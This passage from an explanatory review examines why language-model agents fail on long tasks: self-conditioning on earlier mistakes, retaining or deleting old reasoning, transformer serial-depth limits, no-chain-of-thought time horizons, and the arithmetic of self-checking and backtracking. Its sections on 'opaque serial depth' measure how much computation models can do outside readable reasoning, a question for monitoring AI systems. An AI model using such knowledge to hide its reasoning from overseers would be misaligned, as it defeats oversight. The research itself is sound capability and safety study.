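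Mouseli and Moayedi also tested what happens when an old note becomes false. The agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but then a message announced a change that meant the file was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could see its old notes, and in 10 of 75 when it couldn't. With fresh reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21 of 75. Fresh reasoning made the agent respond to the new event more often, but the old note still had some influence.

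These notes were correct when the agent wrote them, so this isn't strictly self-conditioning, but the mechanism is probably similar. In both tasks, the context contains a false statement by the model and all the information needed to correct it. A model that answers immediately relies on the statement, but reasoning first lets it go back to the information. If so, thinking should protect a model much less when that information is missing, for instance because software has cut it from a long context.

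### Mistakes inside the current reasoning

Fresh reasoning can make a model depend on that reasoning instead of its history. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning written for a slightly different history, in which one file's lock status was switched, the agent followed that reasoning even though it contradicted the real history. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that reasoning models could identify unhelpful thoughts but struggled to recover when the same thoughts were placed in their own reasoning. Short irrelevant thoughts distracted larger models more than smaller ones.

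Size does help with some mistakes of this kind. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put errors into the written reasoning of 13 models. Small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy after a wrong calculation, and larger models lost much less. Perhaps a large model can spot one wrong sum in a chain but picks up a pattern from a hundred wrong answers in a row. Whatever the reason, Sinha and colleagues' result that scaling doesn't help applies to mistakes in earlier turns and shouldn't be generalized to every mistake in the context.

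### When agents keep their old reasoning

If deleting old reasoning were what protects thinking models, agents that keep it should do worse. Developers disagree on whether to keep it. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek advises discarding it and Anthropic's servers strip it from old turns, while OpenAI recommends carrying it forward and Google warns that results may get worse without it.

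Li and colleagues ran eight open models on tasks that took two to eight turns and required calls to software tools. They either kept all the reasoning or deleted it from earlier turns, leaving the agent's actions and their results in place. Some of the success rates were:

| Model | Old reasoning kept | Old reasoning deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
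| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |

Deletion clearly helped only two models, Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-14B, and the second solved almost nothing with or without it. It severely hurt two others. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the effect on the three 32B models ranged from no change to near-total collapse. Li and colleagues suspect that training explains them, but they didn't test this.

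Success rates also don't measure extra work. Qwen3-8B finished one task both with and without its old reasoning, but it needed 6 tool calls with it and 410 without it. The results for Qwen3 aren't settled, either. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping old reasoning improved the scores of Qwen3 models by about 2–5% on multi-turn tasks from the same benchmark. Mouseli and Moayedi found that in longer runs of sixteen turns, keeping the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of violations from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the model reasoned afresh on every turn.

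So old reasoning is often useful and seldom does much harm, which suggests that deleting it is not the main source of protection. But these experiments measure the overall value of old reasoning, right and wrong together. A more direct test would plant wrong answers, along with the wrong reasoning that led to them, in the history of a thinking model that keeps both. None of these experiments does this, though an agent that keeps its old reasoning has both in its history after every mistake.

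One result looks like evidence that thinking models do self-condition. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen models, two of them in thinking mode, on sessions of four unrelated problems. When the first answer in a mathematics session was right, accuracy on the later problems was 93.4% with the earlier problems in context and 94.0% without them. When the first answer was wrong, accuracy was 60.4% with the earlier problems in context and 80.1% without them.

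However, He and colleagues didn't plant the wrong answers, and models make more of them on hard sets of problems. On the hardest set, the 2025 AIME, history lowered the two thinking models' scores by an average of 18 and 20 points across all sessions, including those that began with a right answer. Much of the gap could therefore come from the kind of problem. The gap is still a reason for caution about Sinha and colleagues' result, which comes from one family of models doing one kind of arithmetic.

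### Hiding mistakes and checking for them

If seeing its old mistakes leads a model to make new ones, removing them from the context may help. Sinha and colleagues tried this on Gemma3 12B, a standard model, with a sliding window that kept only the most recent turns. The model lasted longer with smaller windows. The researchers got the idea from seeing that thinking models don't refer back to earlier answers, and they conclude that keeping errors from building up in the context is a promising way to make agents more reliable.

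The window hides earlier mistakes, but it also shortens the context, which is its only effect in a run with no mistakes so far. Shortening the context removes the earlier words, so the model can't add them up again and depends completely on the last total. A thinking model that re-adds everything instead uses all the old words and none of the old totals. The experiment shows that trimming the context can help a standard model, but it is weak evidence about how thinking works. Sinha and colleagues also note that a fixed window suits only tasks where the latest state is all that matters.

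Asking the models to check themselves gave mixed results. On every turn, they were told to verify the last total, recalculating the whole history if necessary, before adding the next word. Gemma3 models with a chain of thought improved at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the context filled up sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it had without them. Thinking Qwen3 models gained almost nothing. They often failed at the check and sometimes made arithmetic errors while recalculating. Rechecking a hundred additions is also a long task in which errors compound.

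Supplying the correct state from outside works much better. When Serval put the true count before every message, all 20 runs with a corrupted count returned to the right number within two steps. A single reminder wasn't reliable. In a test with irrelevant text before each message, Serval gave one reminder after the first counting error. Eight of 15 runs then stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again. A real system would need a trustworthy source for the count, and if it had one, it might not need the model to keep count at all.

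Rewriting a history to hide a mistake can do harm when the mistake has changed something outside the conversation. In the adding task, correcting the transcript also corrects the total, which exists nowhere else. But if an agent has written a wrong value to a database, the value stays there after the transcript is corrected. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 such moments, edited the record, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then counted how many of the next few entries ended up correct.

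With the record unedited, the figure was 50%. Changing the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value, although the wrong one was still in place, lowered the figure to 44%. A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Part of that gain is unsurprising because the note contained an answer, and most of the gain was on the entry the note named. But the falsified record contained the same answer and lowered the figure, so for this kind of work it seems better to label a mistake than to erase it from the record.

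### Signs of the effect in real agents

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They examined failed runs from three benchmarks, which Zhu and colleagues had annotated, and identified those in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. They estimate that these make up about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (shopping on a simulated website) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text).

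These figures are rough. The labels are manual judgements based on someone else's description of each failure, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a step in such tasks was correct is subjective. The categories they matched include overlong plans and misjudged progress, which can have other causes. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it has no better idea, in which case it would do so even if its first attempt were hidden. Finally, the percentages cover only failed runs, and there is no count of how often successful agents repeated themselves.

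Newer work has larger samples but doesn't settle the question of cause. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify every mistake in a set of failed runs as either a new fault or a consequence of an earlier one. Among mistaken actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, only 35% were new faults. When nothing visibly broke, agents noticed their own mistake in only about one run in seven. The "consequence" category includes both inherited errors and new ones that an earlier mistake made more likely, so the other 65% doesn't measure self-conditioning.

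*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a programming case in which GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Self-conditioning would produce this gap, but so would some files being harder to edit than others, since a failed edit is a sign of a hard file.

A history of mistakes can also help if it includes the repairs. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. An agent may be following the example of its earlier repair, just as it follows the example of its earlier mistakes when it self-conditions. Or some types of error may just be easy to fix whenever they occur.

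## How many steps a model can do in one answer

When all the words of the adding task arrive in one message, the test measures how many additions a model can do before it answers. Standard models that answer directly manage very few, while thinking models manage hundreds, and one has managed more than two thousand. The difference is partly due to how the network is built.

### Serial computation per token

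Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers for every token in the context, using what the layer below produced for that token and the tokens before it. It can't use results from the layers above. A model with 60 layers therefore does 60 rounds of work, each building on the last, and then has to produce a token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer input gives each layer more tokens to process at once but doesn't add any layers.

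A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. The software adds each token to the context and runs the network again, so a result from the last layer can go back through all the layers. A thousand tokens of reasoning means a thousand passes, each able to build on the one before. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries no more information than five decimal digits, but that is enough for a running total.

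*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes what the extra passes add, treating each written token as a kind of memory that the next pass can read and update. Earlier theory had shown that a transformer without this memory can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided its gates can take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that many step-by-step problems are outside this class.

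The power of a transformer that writes depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most; Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where this helps |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do (a device that reads its input once and moves between a fixed number of states) |
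| About n² | Also whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The third row covers tasks like the adding task, where the model reads a list and writes one update per item. The general result behind the table, ignoring logarithmic factors, is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t steps. CoT(t) is the set that some transformer can solve with t written steps. CoT(t) includes every problem in TIME(t), and a Turing machine can solve every problem in CoT(t) in at most about t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

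The proof that intermediate steps let a model do more assumes an idealised network, with all-or-nothing attention and a slightly modified form of normalisation. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never produce them. The limit on direct answers is firmer because it applies to any weights. However, it concerns inputs that grow without bound, so it does not give the length at which a particular model will fail.

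He and colleagues measured how long a sequence small transformers can track. A regular twenty-sided die can sit in 60 orientations. The model reads a sequence of rotations and has to name the final orientation. A network with a fixed number of layers can't solve this type of problem at every length. Without written steps, networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers kept track of about 8, 30 and 110 rotations, and making the input longer did not raise these numbers. They can exceed the number of layers because a network can combine neighbouring rotations in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on.

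Models that wrote the current orientation after every rotation solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced this writing with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 orientations. Filler gives the network more positions to work on but doesn't carry any result from the last layer back to the first. Wei and colleagues had similarly found that a row of dots did not replace written working.

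Developers could in principle add more layers instead. To compare designs, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defined the length of the longest computation that a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Any longer serial computation has to go through the written text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the definition and give an approximation for a standard transformer:

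depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the number of values the network holds for each token, and S is the number of tokens in the context. The logarithms appear because adding n numbers two at a time takes log₂ n rounds. A model with 60 layers, d = 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the context raises it by about 1%.

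Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers, with a few exceptions such as Kimi K3, and has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have added serial computation mainly by having models write more. A model that writes a chain of 10,000 tokens runs through all its layers 10,000 times. Some experimental designs feed the network's internal numbers back in directly or run the same layers repeatedly, which adds depth without adding text.

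### Adding numbers and multiplying matrices

Addition does not strictly require working step by step. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, and a single layer can average all the tokens in the context at once. Multiplying that average by the count gives the sum. In theory, a fixed number of layers could therefore add up a list of any length, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a future model might learn to do so. A low step count on the adding task reflects current training, and a transformer could do better without writing out intermediate steps.

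For this reason they added a second test, in which each word stands for a 2×2 matrix and the model has to multiply the matrices in order. Order matters here. With two matrices from their prompt,

[2 1; 0 1] × [1 0; 1 1] = [3 1; 1 1]

[1 0; 1 1] × [2 1; 0 1] = [2 1; 2 2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. An average throws the order away, so the trick that works for sums doesn't work here. Part of the work can still happen in parallel. A network could multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs and then multiply the results, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 matrices. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, and complexity theorists believe that no fixed number is enough for every length.

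Sinha and colleagues gave each model 50 versions of the matrix task, with entries between −9 and 9. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, while those that could write out their reasoning did substantially better, as they had on the adding task.

The theoretical limit doesn't explain the failure at two matrices. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes two lookups, eight multiplications and four additions, and a fixed number of layers can do this because most of these operations can run in parallel. Sinha and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of small operations in each step. The test shows that written reasoning helps on a task with no known shortcut, but not that direct answers fail because the list of matrices is too long for the model's layers.

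The experiments by He and colleagues point the same way. They described the rotation problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, with sequences of 4 to 16 rotations. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right at any length. The result was the same for a version of the problem equivalent to adding up minutes on a clock, which a fixed number of layers could solve. (The prompt gave arbitrary names to the positions, so the models would have had to discover the arithmetic for themselves.)

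In another test, small transformers were trained to write only every second, fourth or later orientation, so each written step covered several rotations. These models stayed at chance, and only those that wrote every orientation solved the task. The models had four layers, enough to track about 30 rotations in a single pass when training supplied the correct orientation at every position. They therefore had enough depth for two rotations per step, and more likely failed because they did not learn to combine the rotations during training.

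Written steps seem to help for two reasons. The model can't complete a long enough serial task without them. Even on much shorter tasks, they divide the work into pieces small enough for the network to have learned to do reliably, which amounts to raising p. The second reason must explain most of the gain on the adding task, because the theory allows a direct answer there.

### The step counts

To find how many additions a model can do in one answer, Sinha and colleagues ran a binary search over K, the number of words in the message. If at least 80% of the totals were right, they tried a larger K, and otherwise a smaller one, halving the range each time until they reached the largest K that passed. The last column of the table converts each count into the error rate per step that would produce it under the compounding baseline:

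implied error = 1 − 0.8^(1/K)

| Model | Way of answering | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best standard models | Direct | about 6 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | fewer than 4 | more than 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thinking | more than 100 | less than 0.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking | 120 | 0.19% |
| Grok 4 | Thinking | 384 | 0.058% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Thinking | 432 | 0.052% |
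| GPT-5 | Thinking | 2,176 | 0.010% |

These figures are from the final version of the paper. In the first version, which is still widely quoted, DeepSeek-V3 failed at two steps, DeepSeek-R1 completed 200 and GPT-5 completed just over 1,000.

DeepSeek-R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3 in two ways, because it writes before it answers and has had reinforcement learning. Prompting V3 to think step by step considerably raised the number of steps it could do, but R1 still stayed well ahead. When Sinha and colleagues let the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma3 models write out their reasoning and gave them ten words per turn, the larger models in each family lasted for more turns.

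Small differences between the counts mean little. To save money, Sinha and colleagues ran only 20 to 50 versions of the task per frontier model. With 20 versions, a model passes if it gets at least 16 right, and a model whose true accuracy is 70% does that about 24% of the time. Under the baseline, such a model's true horizon at 80% would be 37% shorter than the K it passed. A lucky result early in a binary search also sends the rest of the search into the wrong range. Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet could easily swap places if someone repeated the test. GPT-5's roughly fivefold lead is too large to come from this kind of luck.

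The small number of steps a model can do in a direct answer matters because many agent systems tell the model to act immediately, to fit more actions into the context. Sinha and colleagues warn that such a model may be unable to combine more than a few pieces of information before each action.

### Why the implied error is not a measured error

The implied error is the error rate per step at which a model that never repaired anything would get the same score. A thinking model can repair mistakes before it gives the total, so an implied error of 0.01% doesn't necessarily mean that it adds wrongly only once in 10,000 attempts. It could instead slip on 1% of its additions and then catch and repair 99 out of 100 slips.

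For direct answers, the 3.7% figure is even further from a real error rate. The model computes the whole total in one pass, with a few more passes to write the digits, instead of doing six additions one after another, so there are no separate steps that could each fail at that rate.

The conversion also assumes that accuracy declines exponentially. A model that was perfect up to 432 words and always wrong after that would have the same count as one whose accuracy fell exponentially. If the decline is exponential, GPT-5 should be 50% accurate at about 6,760 words and 99% accurate at about 98, but these predictions come from a single point on the curve.

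The token limit gives a rough idea of how many of its own errors a model could have corrected. Sinha and colleagues allowed thinking models 32,000 tokens and say that this was enough for the computation. If the same limit applied to GPT-5 in the final test, it had about 15 tokens for each of its 2,176 words, enough to write a word, its value and the new total once, but hardly twice. In that case, GPT-5 could have rechecked only a small part of the list, and most of its additions must have been right the first time. At its own limit, Claude 4 Sonnet had about 74 tokens per word, enough to check everything several times, but the count doesn't show how it used them.

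### Counts on 2026 models

The models in the table date from 2025. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reports a similar test on three newer models. The prompt gave a starting value and a list of signed numbers to add in order. Each step was a little easier than in the adding task because the model didn't have to look the numbers up. Dai and Fan tried lists of up to 320 numbers and looked for the length beyond which most answers were wrong, a weaker standard than 80% accuracy.

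Gemini 3.7 Flash reached that point at 276 updates. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra had not reached it by 320, where the test stopped. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on essentially every list, and GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 95% of them. If GPT-5.6 Terra's failures became more common with length as the baseline predicts, its error rate would be about 0.03% per update, slightly lower than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.052% on the harder task.

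The result for Claude Sonnet 5 is only a lower limit, so it doesn't show whether the model would get past GPT-5's 2,176. None of the three models is its developer's strongest as of late 2026. The ceiling of 320 was high enough for Dai and Fan's purpose, which was to compare running totals with counting identical letters, a task that looks much easier.

Newer models do surprisingly badly at counting. Claude Sonnet 5 can keep a running total through 320 updates but loses count of a row of letters after 89. Across 205 models, the median limit was 50 letters and the highest was 627. Reasoning barely helped. Among 77 models that can run with or without it, the median change in the limit was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

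Dai and Fan attribute this to whether the model can find its place in the input again. After writing a running total, it can find the next number in the list by the text around it and continue. If all the items look the same, writing "45 so far" doesn't help it find the forty-sixth. When they read the reasoning behind wrong counts, they most often found that the model had written the sequence out again and counted its own copy, which no longer matched the original. Written steps provide serial computation, but the model also has to identify which item to process at each step.

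### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Step counts on artificial tasks don't show how much a model can do on ordinary questions without writing out its reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a project with Redwood Research, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this by how long the tasks take people. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and other subjects. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

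They estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would need for each question. Some benchmarks already had measured times, and for others they ran small trials. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest from examples. They then calculated each model's time horizon with METR's method, which fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time.

GPT-5.5's time horizon without a chain of thought was about three minutes. For leading models, this horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019. Ward and colleagues compare this with a doubling time of 182 days for METR's software tasks, on which models can reason in writing. Over two years, the first rate multiplies a horizon by about four and the second by sixteen. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4, and they attribute this to written reasoning, which has brought most of the gains in capability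 since then. The slow growth without a chain of thought fits the slow growth in depth that Sheffield and colleagues found.

The difference between the two rates is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 373-day doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182. The two trends also come from different tasks, since METR's are long software projects and most of Ward and colleagues' are short questions. But the 373-day estimate held up when Ward and colleagues left out individual models or used only measured human times, and the doubling times for separate subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days.

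A second measure of difficulty doesn't depend on human times. It is the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, a small thinking model, used in a successful attempt when given eight tries at each question. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 answers about half of the questions for which o3-mini needs 1,500 tokens. On this scale the horizon doubles every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days.

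The length of a chain only loosely reflects the serial work a question requires. If GPT-5.5 can answer without o3-mini's 1,500 tokens, the question did not strictly need 1,500 sequential passes. o3-mini may have used some of those tokens for repetition and checks, and others for intermediate results that a larger network can compute in parallel or has already learned. Ward and colleagues say that their benchmarks include some factual recall, so the horizon doesn't measure reasoning alone. The horizon may also be too low, because a model trained to reason in writing could do unusually badly when made to answer immediately.

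Three minutes is a long time compared with the counts for direct answers. At ten additions a minute, a person could do 30 in that time, whereas the best standard models in Sinha and colleagues' test managed about six. GPT-5.5 is newer and might do better than those models. The time horizon is also an average over many kinds of questions, and a question that takes a person three minutes may need only a few steps in sequence if most of the time goes on reading, recalling facts or working through separate parts that a network can handle together. A running total has to be worked out one addition after another, unless the model has learned to add the whole list at once. Rotation puzzles offer even fewer shortcuts, and thinking models that manage hundreds of additions can fail on them after a handful of moves.

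## Checking, backtracking and search inside one chain of thought

Writing out intermediate results makes each step easier, but a thinking model can also use its chain of thought to test a step and take it back. In a Sudoku, it might guess that an empty cell holds a 4, fill in three more cells, notice two 7s in one row, and return to the first cell to try a 6. This is search in the computer-science sense, in which a program proposes a step, tests it, abandons it if it fails, and resumes from an earlier point. The model goes back by restating the earlier position and continuing from there, and the abandoned steps stay in the context.

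Researchers count backtracking in different ways. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts it only when the reasoning identifies an earlier error or changes course, and counts comparisons between valid options separately. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts words such as "but", "wait" and "hmm", which also appear in chains that never backtrack.

The placement of checks strongly affects how errors compound. At 99% accuracy per step, only one in about 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-step task is free of mistakes, so a model with a perfect check only on finished answers would need about 23,000 full attempts on average. With a perfect check after every step, it would have to redo only about ten steps. Distributed search takes this second approach, spreading attempts and checks over many points in one chain or over many separate model calls. The literature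 has no settled name for it. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) calls search within a chain "sequential search", and other papers use their own names for particular procedures.

### The arithmetic of checking and retrying

Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong, checks each step, catches 90% of the errors and redoes those steps. Out of 1,000 attempts, 990 are right, 1 is wrong but passes the check, and 9 are wrong and are redone. The 991 steps that pass enter the chain, so its accuracy per step is 990/991, or about 99.9%. The 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 690.

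That check never rejects a correct step. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, derive the general formula. If a is the share of correct steps that the check rejects (false alarms) and b is the share of wrong steps that it accepts (misses), the accuracy of the accepted steps is

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

The table applies this to a model with p = 0.99 and a check that misses 10% of errors.

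| False alarms (a) | Accuracy of accepted steps | Horizon at 50% | Attempts per accepted step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 99.90% | 687 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 99.89% | 618 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 99.80% | 343 | 2.02 |
| 90% | 99.00% | 69 | 10 |
| 95% | 98.02% | 35 | 19.8 |

When errors are rare, checking multiplies the horizon by about (1 − a)/b, where a is the fraction of correct steps the check rejects and b is the fraction of wrong steps it accepts. Checking therefore helps only if a + b is less than 1, which means the check must reject wrong steps more often than correct ones. A check that rejects 90% of both correct and wrong steps makes the chain ten times as long without extending the horizon. A check that rejects correct steps more often than wrong ones shortens the horizon.

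A moderate rate of false alarms mostly slows the model down. If a check rejects half of all correct steps, the horizon is still five times as long as without checking, but the model has to do twice the work. Yu and colleagues argue that false alarms are worse than misses when the token budget is tight, because the model may run out of tokens before it finishes.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a rejected step is probably harder than average. In the extreme case, the model gets the step wrong every time, so it either accepts a wrong result or keeps retrying forever. Like the permanent errors in the two-state model, such steps limit the horizon however well the model checks the others.

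Even when all the assumptions hold, the success rate is p′ⁿ, which still falls exponentially with the number of steps n. A model that checks each step does better than the baseline calculated from its per-step accuracy without checking, but it only matches the baseline calculated from its per-step accuracy with checking.

### Going back more than one step

A mistake that passes the first check may become obvious later, as in the Sudoku example. Yu and colleagues analyze a procedure that allows a fixed number of attempts at each step. If the check rejects all of them, the model also rejects the previous step and retries it.

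One of their examples uses a weak model and a weak check, with p = 0.8, 30% false alarms and 20% misses. Once the model has gone wrong, the check rejects 80% of its further steps. For a 50-step task, their formulas give these success rates:

| Procedure | Success at 50 steps |
| --- | --- |
| No checking | 0.001% |
| Retry rejected steps only | 3% |
| Go back after four rejected attempts | 76% |

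In the last row, success stays at about 76% however long the task gets, instead of falling exponentially. After a mistake, each attempt has a 20% chance of acceptance, so four attempts yield 0.8 accepted steps on average. Because this is less than one, wrong branches die out, and the search returns to a point before the mistake. From a correct point, each attempt has a 56% chance of being both right and accepted, so correct branches usually survive.

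Going back further works only if the check rejects steps more often after a mistake than before one (here 80% against 40%). A mistake in a Sudoku grid tends to produce visible contradictions. In long multiplication, a wrong intermediate total looks as plausible as the right one, and the model can find the mistake only by recalculating. When Yu and colleagues trained tiny transformers on both tasks, going back further worked better than simple retrying on Sudoku but not on multiplication. The adding task is like multiplication in this respect. Proofs and programs with tests are probably more like Sudoku.

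### How often models repair a mistake

Researchers usually measure repair by planting a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the model continues correctly as if the mistake weren't there, openly corrects it, or builds on it.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted wrong sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four open thinking models. Qwen3-4B recovered within its reasoning in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH500, a harder set of problems. The other three models, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases on GSM8K, but in 55–78% of cases they gave the right final answer even though their reasoning still contained the mistake.

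Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, and counting phrases like "wait, that's wrong" misses it. Hidden self-correction probably helps little on long tasks, because the model has to correct the result within the few tokens of its final answer. That may be possible for a school word problem, but not for hundreds of additions.

Models are much worse at repairing their own mistakes than planted ones. Without tampering, the smallest R1-trained model's reasoning ended in a wrong result on 17.5% of the GSM8K problems, and the final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. A planted mistake is usually one the model wouldn't have made, so it is easy to recognise, whereas the model's own mistake, if it survives to the end of the reasoning, has already passed whatever checks the model ran. Experiments with planted mistakes therefore probably overestimate how often models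 recover from their own.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Models recover from dead ends more often after reinforcement learning. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on solved mazes and then with reinforcement learning. They placed the models in 2,500 dead ends, where the only way to the goal was to reverse the last move. Reinforcement learning raised the average probability of reversing from 0.7% to 15% for Qwen3-8B and from 6% to 17% for SmolLM3-3B. Even the better model would still fail to turn back more than four times out of five.

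*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar change in agents. Two versions of a model continued from the same 191 partial runs, each containing a failed tool call. The version trained with reinforcement learning fixed the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

Models seem to have these skills to some degree before the training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that thinking models mainly learn when to do so. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) fits this account. Across 80 physics problems with 100 attempts each, reinforcement learning left the total amount of backtracking almost unchanged. But after training, the model backtracked more in successful attempts and less in failed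 ones, where the rate fell from 31.4 to 27.7 times per attempt.

Training models to imitate examples has worked less well. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial mistakes followed by corrections did not teach models to correct themselves. In the quantum field theory experiment, training on worked solutions suppressed backtracking in both successful and failed attempts.

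Reinforcement learning can also increase checking without improving the checks. In Yu and colleagues' small transformers, it lowered the false-alarm rate but raised the miss rate, so the models became more likely to accept their own steps. The researchers attribute this to the limited token budget in training, which false alarms use up. Nobody has shown that this happens in large models.

Frequent backtracking tends to accompany wrong answers. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B at AIME problems. Isolated early repairs were often compatible with a right answer, but chains that ended wrong more often had clusters of backtracking near the end. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* found fewer backtracks in correct chains than in incorrect ones for every model and benchmark. Difficulty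 could explain much of this, since hard problems cause both more backtracking and more failures.

### Correcting an error and never making it

A model that makes an error on 0.1% of its steps and never checks them has almost the same horizon as one that makes errors on 1% and catches nine out of ten. But the second model depends on its checks, so it does worse than the first when a step can't be undone or errors are hard to spot.

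In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight thinking models, using 3,427 chains of thought on mathematics problems from each. They defined reflection as everything after the first possible final answer in a chain. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17–48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

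They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Gain in accuracy of the first answer | Gain from later reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiroMind-M1, 7B | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1, 32B | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most first answers were already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing therefore rescued about a fifth of the problems the model would otherwise have got wrong. The true share would be somewhat lower if the software sometimes stopped the model before it had reached an answer.

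The more serious problem is that the first answer can come after thousands of tokens. If the model makes an error in the third line and corrects it in the fifth before reaching the right answer, this counts as a correct first try. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reinforcement learning increased the number of checking words both before and after the correct answer first appeared. The results of Kang and colleagues are good evidence that rechecking a finished answer adds little, but they don't show how many errors the models corrected before reaching it, which would require grading the individual steps.

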